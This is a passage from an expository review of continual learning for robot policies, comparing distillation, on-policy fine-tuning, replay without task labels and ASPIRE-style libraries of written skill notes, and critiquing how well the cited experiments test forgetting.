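ACCRUE and CIDER give conflicting evidence about how to distil. ACCRUE penalises the squared difference between old and new actions. In CIDER, this kind of loss preserved only 17% success on the first task after the robot learned the second, while losses that compared whole probability distributions preserved 100%. ACCRUE's actor only has to retain small adjustments to a large policy's proposals, so approximately matching the old actions may be enough.

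#### Fine-tuning the large model itself

*Towards Long-Lived Robots* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to the VLA model itself. Zhu and colleagues describe it as on-policy training that lets the model keep adapting without the severe loss of skill common in supervised fine-tuning. According to Kim and colleagues, the training signal comes from demonstrations, and the method first fine-tunes the model on the complete set of tasks. This stage requires more than task boundaries, because the robot needs examples of its future tasks before the stream begins.

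### What carries over to a stream without task labels

All of these experiments divide training into known tasks, and those that use demonstrations also repeat the data. On LIBERO, Pi0 made roughly eight passes over each new task's data and GR00T made about 16. The experiments are therefore only indirect evidence about a household robot that sees each moment once and gets no signal when its task changes.

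Replay should carry over best to learning without task labels, since reservoir sampling doesn't need them. But the experiments on LIBERO and the real arms guaranteed every old task a place in memory. Without labels, a memory of 1,000 moments would hold about ten from a task that makes up 1% of the stream. With that few, GR00T and Pi0 forgot most of what they had learned. Holding 1,000 moments of that task would take 100,000 slots, or about 30 gigabytes of uncompressed images from two small cameras.

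Many robots can manage that, but a job that makes up 0.1% of the stream would need ten times as much. CIDER's drop from 100% to 78% is another reason to replay rare jobs at a higher rate than they occur in the data.

Distillation would need a different signal for when to save a copy of the policy, unless the robot stored the policy's outputs with each memory, as in Dark Experience Replay.

On-policy training may be easier to run without task boundaries, because the version in *Simple Recipe Works* needed no replay. However, Kim and colleagues note that in the method's original experiments, the model was first fine-tuned on the full set of tasks. A robot facing an unfamiliar task would not have had that training.

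The experiments also don't show how well a large policy learns a new skill from a single pass through the data. Pi0 needed few updates, but only to regain a skill it had already learned.

Among the 2026 experiments discussed so far, the Yale test of the four-legged robot comes closest to these conditions, but the robot's policy was much smaller than a VLA model and the researchers didn't measure forgetting. A direct test could train Pi0 on each LIBERO demonstration once, with a fixed memory and a stream of overlapping tasks, while a separate evaluator kept the task labels.

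### Keeping experience outside the weights

A robot can also leave its network unchanged, like the agents in EmbodiedCLBench, and store what it learns as text or code.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ASPIRE*, built such a system at NVIDIA with several universities. A language model writes a program that controls the robot through ready-made functions for recognising objects, planning grasps and moving. The system works as follows:

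1. The robot runs the program on several practice versions of a task.
2. The system records every function call, with its result and camera images from just before and after.
3. The model uses these records to find the cause of a failure, then changes the program and tries again.
4. If the repair works, the model writes a short note about the problem, when the solution applies and how to carry it out, sometimes with a sketch of the code.
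5. A second copy of the model tries the original task using the note. The note enters a shared library only if this attempt reproduces the success.

In one example, a robot saw a radio on a table but couldn't reach it because the collision-avoidance software rejected the robot's planned position as too close to the table edge. The model wrote a routine that approached the radio from other angles, and the library kept that method for use with other objects.

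#### Evidence that the notes help

Lu and colleagues built a library from 90 short LIBERO tasks, then used it on longer tasks the robot had not practiced. The robot succeeded in 31% of attempts, compared with 4% for an earlier system that also writes robot programs, and its success rate rose as the library grew.

Notes written by one model can also help another model control a different robot. On a real two-armed robot, another company's model used notes from simulations of a single arm. With the note about lifting a soda can, the model succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts, up from 13 without it, and processed almost 90% less text. With a note about drawers, it succeeded in 11 of 20 attempts, up from 0.

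In a test closer to online learning, GPT-6 Astra used the same robot to try to solve a Rubik's Cube in three consecutive episodes. It took notes on how to hold the cube and turn one layer. It didn't solve the cube in the first episode but succeeded in the next two, and the average time per turn fell from 17 minutes to three. The notes may explain only part of the gain, because all three episodes took place in one session and the model could also draw on its record of earlier attempts. A person gave the model initial guidance and reset the scene between episodes.

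Huang and colleagues found in EmbodiedCLBench that practice on simple household tasks helped agents with harder ones, and that most of the benefit came from the first practice task. For two of the agent programs tested, one practice task raised success rates from 8–10% to 28–40%, and adding more, up to six in total, brought no steady gain.

Agents with practice also chose far fewer actions that were impossible in the current situation. The first example may mainly have taught them how the simulator works, such as having to walk up to an object before picking it up. If so, the result is weaker evidence that they can accumulate many separate skills.

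#### What a robot can still lose

A note can leave out a detail the robot needs later. If a robot learns that its owner's microwave door needs a firm second push but writes only "close the door", it may fail the next time even though its weights haven't changed. In EmbodiedCLBench, summaries helped or hurt the same model depending on the software around it.

Notes can also become outdated. ASPIRE checks each note only when it enters the library, so advice about the old microwave remains after the owner buys a new one. NVIDIA's *Auto Discover /skills for Robots*, a page about the system, acknowledges that entries can become redundant, too specific or misleading as the library grows. Rechecking them would help, but each check on a real robot takes time and may require someone to reset the scene.

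The robot must also find the right note. In EmbodiedCLBench, researchers chose practice tasks related to each harder task and gave the agent the results directly. In the real-robot test of ASPIRE, researchers selected the three notes. Neither test shows whether a robot could find one useful note about soup among ten years of records. A model can read only a limited amount at once, and even the Rubik's Cube session required software to condense earlier material.

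Some skills may be impossible to write down as notes. ASPIRE can only combine the functions it has, so it can't easily improve the fine movements inside them. ACCRUE does train fine movements, such as the small adjustments that guide a peg into a tight hole.

ASPIRE also has clearer task boundaries than a household stream. *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026) reports that ASPIRE practises on 15 versions of each LIBERO-Pro task before the final test. The system has access to the current task's identity and can choose the next task from the remaining list.

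#### Whether anyone retested the old tasks

Lu and colleagues returned to five of 20 long tasks after the library was complete. Average success over all 20 rose from 74.6% to 82.2%, using the original scores for the other 15. Placing a bottle in a drawer improved from 0 to 36 successes in 50 attempts. But they chose the five tasks because the first scores were low, and the model practised them again before the second test. The experiment shows that later experience can help with an earlier task, but it doesn't test for forgetting.

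EmbodiedCLBench's main experiments don't return to the practice tasks either. A robot that saves complete programs is well protected against forgetting, because an old program should still work if nothing in the house has changed. ASPIRE's library mostly keeps general repairs instead, so the model may have to write the heating program again. In a proper retest, the model would write that program after months of other jobs, with the full library and no new practice, and its success would be compared with the original's.
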